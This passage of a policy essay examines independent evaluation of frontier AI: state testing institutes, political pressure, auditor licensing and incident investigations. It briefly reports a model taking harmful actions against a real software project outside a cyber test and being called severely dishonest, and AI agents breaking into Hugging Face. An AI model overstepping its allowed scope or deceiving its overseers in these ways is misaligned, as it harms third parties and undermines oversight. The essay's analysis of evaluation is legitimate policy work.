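Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has less power than the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models by agreement and has no legal right to access them, so Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

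Officially, the American center also relies on agreements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said this was not a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department, which includes the center, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, according to Zimmermann. An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

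A developer that saw this happen has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" test. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same ones to every company, or whether a model failed because it was unsafe or because its developer fell out of favor.

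Politics can push a state evaluator toward leniency or harshness. California is home to some of the largest AI companies and wants to keep their taxes and jobs. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he promoted the experts' recommendations in Washington. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the week the recommendations came out. At the federal level, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. None of this shows that politics has changed a test result. But readers don't know which way politics pushes an evaluator, so they can't correct for it as easily as they can for a developer's interest in selling its product.

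Illinois can charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so the program depends less on the state budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a standalone body might be better protected than a government agency from political shifts and salary caps. They also say that whoever licenses evaluators shouldn't conduct evaluations, because the licensor would be judging its competitors. A federal draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the US center license private evaluators. The center would then be both licensor and evaluator unless it stopped testing models itself. The draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, which would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

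### When the evaluator's own test goes wrong

In July 2026 the UK institute ran a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project outside the exercise. The institute had given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. In October the institute published an investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

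The institute looks better if the model was mostly at fault, and Anthropic looks better if the test was badly designed, so each had a stake in the explanation. Anthropic nevertheless called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is credible because it was embarrassing to admit. The institute's replays of the scenario are also useful evidence about the model.

Neither organization was well placed to judge whether the institute should have run the test that way. The institute would be judging itself, and it needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model. Anthropic knows the model well, but it works with the institute regularly and may not want to antagonize a government. Two investigations by organizations that depend on each other are better than one, but they don't replace an investigation by someone independent of both.

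In the United States, one agency regulates aviation and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes, partly so that it can criticize the regulator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the reviewers, METR and Redwood, at least came from outside the company. Brundage and Kalkar propose bodies to audit the auditors, but these would mainly oversee private evaluators, so they might not cover a state institute. A parliamentary committee, a national audit office or another country's institute could review an incident like this one if it had the technical staff and the right to see the records.

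### Would a legal duty lead to better audits?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to change anything important. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about companies testing models for show, which she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent.

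The Gujarat experiment supports both of them. Factories were legally required to be audited under both the old and new systems, but the new system produced much more honest reports. A mandate can produce empty compliance or useful information, depending on how the state designs it. The Illinois law, under which the developer hires its own auditor, looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

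A mandate could also displace more thorough voluntary evaluations. A developer that now invites METR to attack its monitoring system might decide that its yearly Illinois audit is enough, and staff may be less helpful to an inspector they are forced to admit. Those losses would occur only at companies that already cooperate. A voluntary system can't audit a developer that refuses to take part, and that developer may be the one that most needs it. A legal minimum could apply to everyone while leaving companies free to invite evaluators who go further, and regulators could encourage this, for example by inspecting those companies less often.

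### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues complain instead that lawmakers have designed IVOs too narrowly. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act and the California experts' report also concentrate on catastrophes. An AI tool that unfairly rejects job applicants or gives one patient dangerous advice would fall far below the Illinois threshold.

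In their view, this lets developers set the agenda, because the tests then cover what a model can do and how its maker contains it. But a hospital or an employer needs to know how a tool performs in its own workplace. A model that needs no outside evaluation for drafting emails might need it for screening job applicants. They want IVOs to assess particular uses of AI, including the effects on workers and people with disabilities.

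The California report's co-authors reply that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate other harms later. They are right about the institutions, because a state that has learned to license evaluators, protect trade secrets and settle disputes over access can use the same procedures for software used in hiring. Expertise is harder to transfer. Someone who can judge whether a model would help build a biological weapon may know nothing about employment discrimination, and much of the evidence about everyday harms is held by the businesses that use AI, not by its developers.

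There is also a good case for evaluating catastrophic risks first. People who lose a job or receive bad advice can sometimes complain, sue or go to an existing regulator, and frequent harms leave data to learn from. A rare disaster offers no such series of early cases. While specialists are scarce, it makes sense to use them where other protections are weakest. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses of AI don't need an IVO, because a company's own testing or existing rules are enough. Connecticut's pilot will be worth watching because the state, not the developer, decides which risks and harms its evaluators look for.
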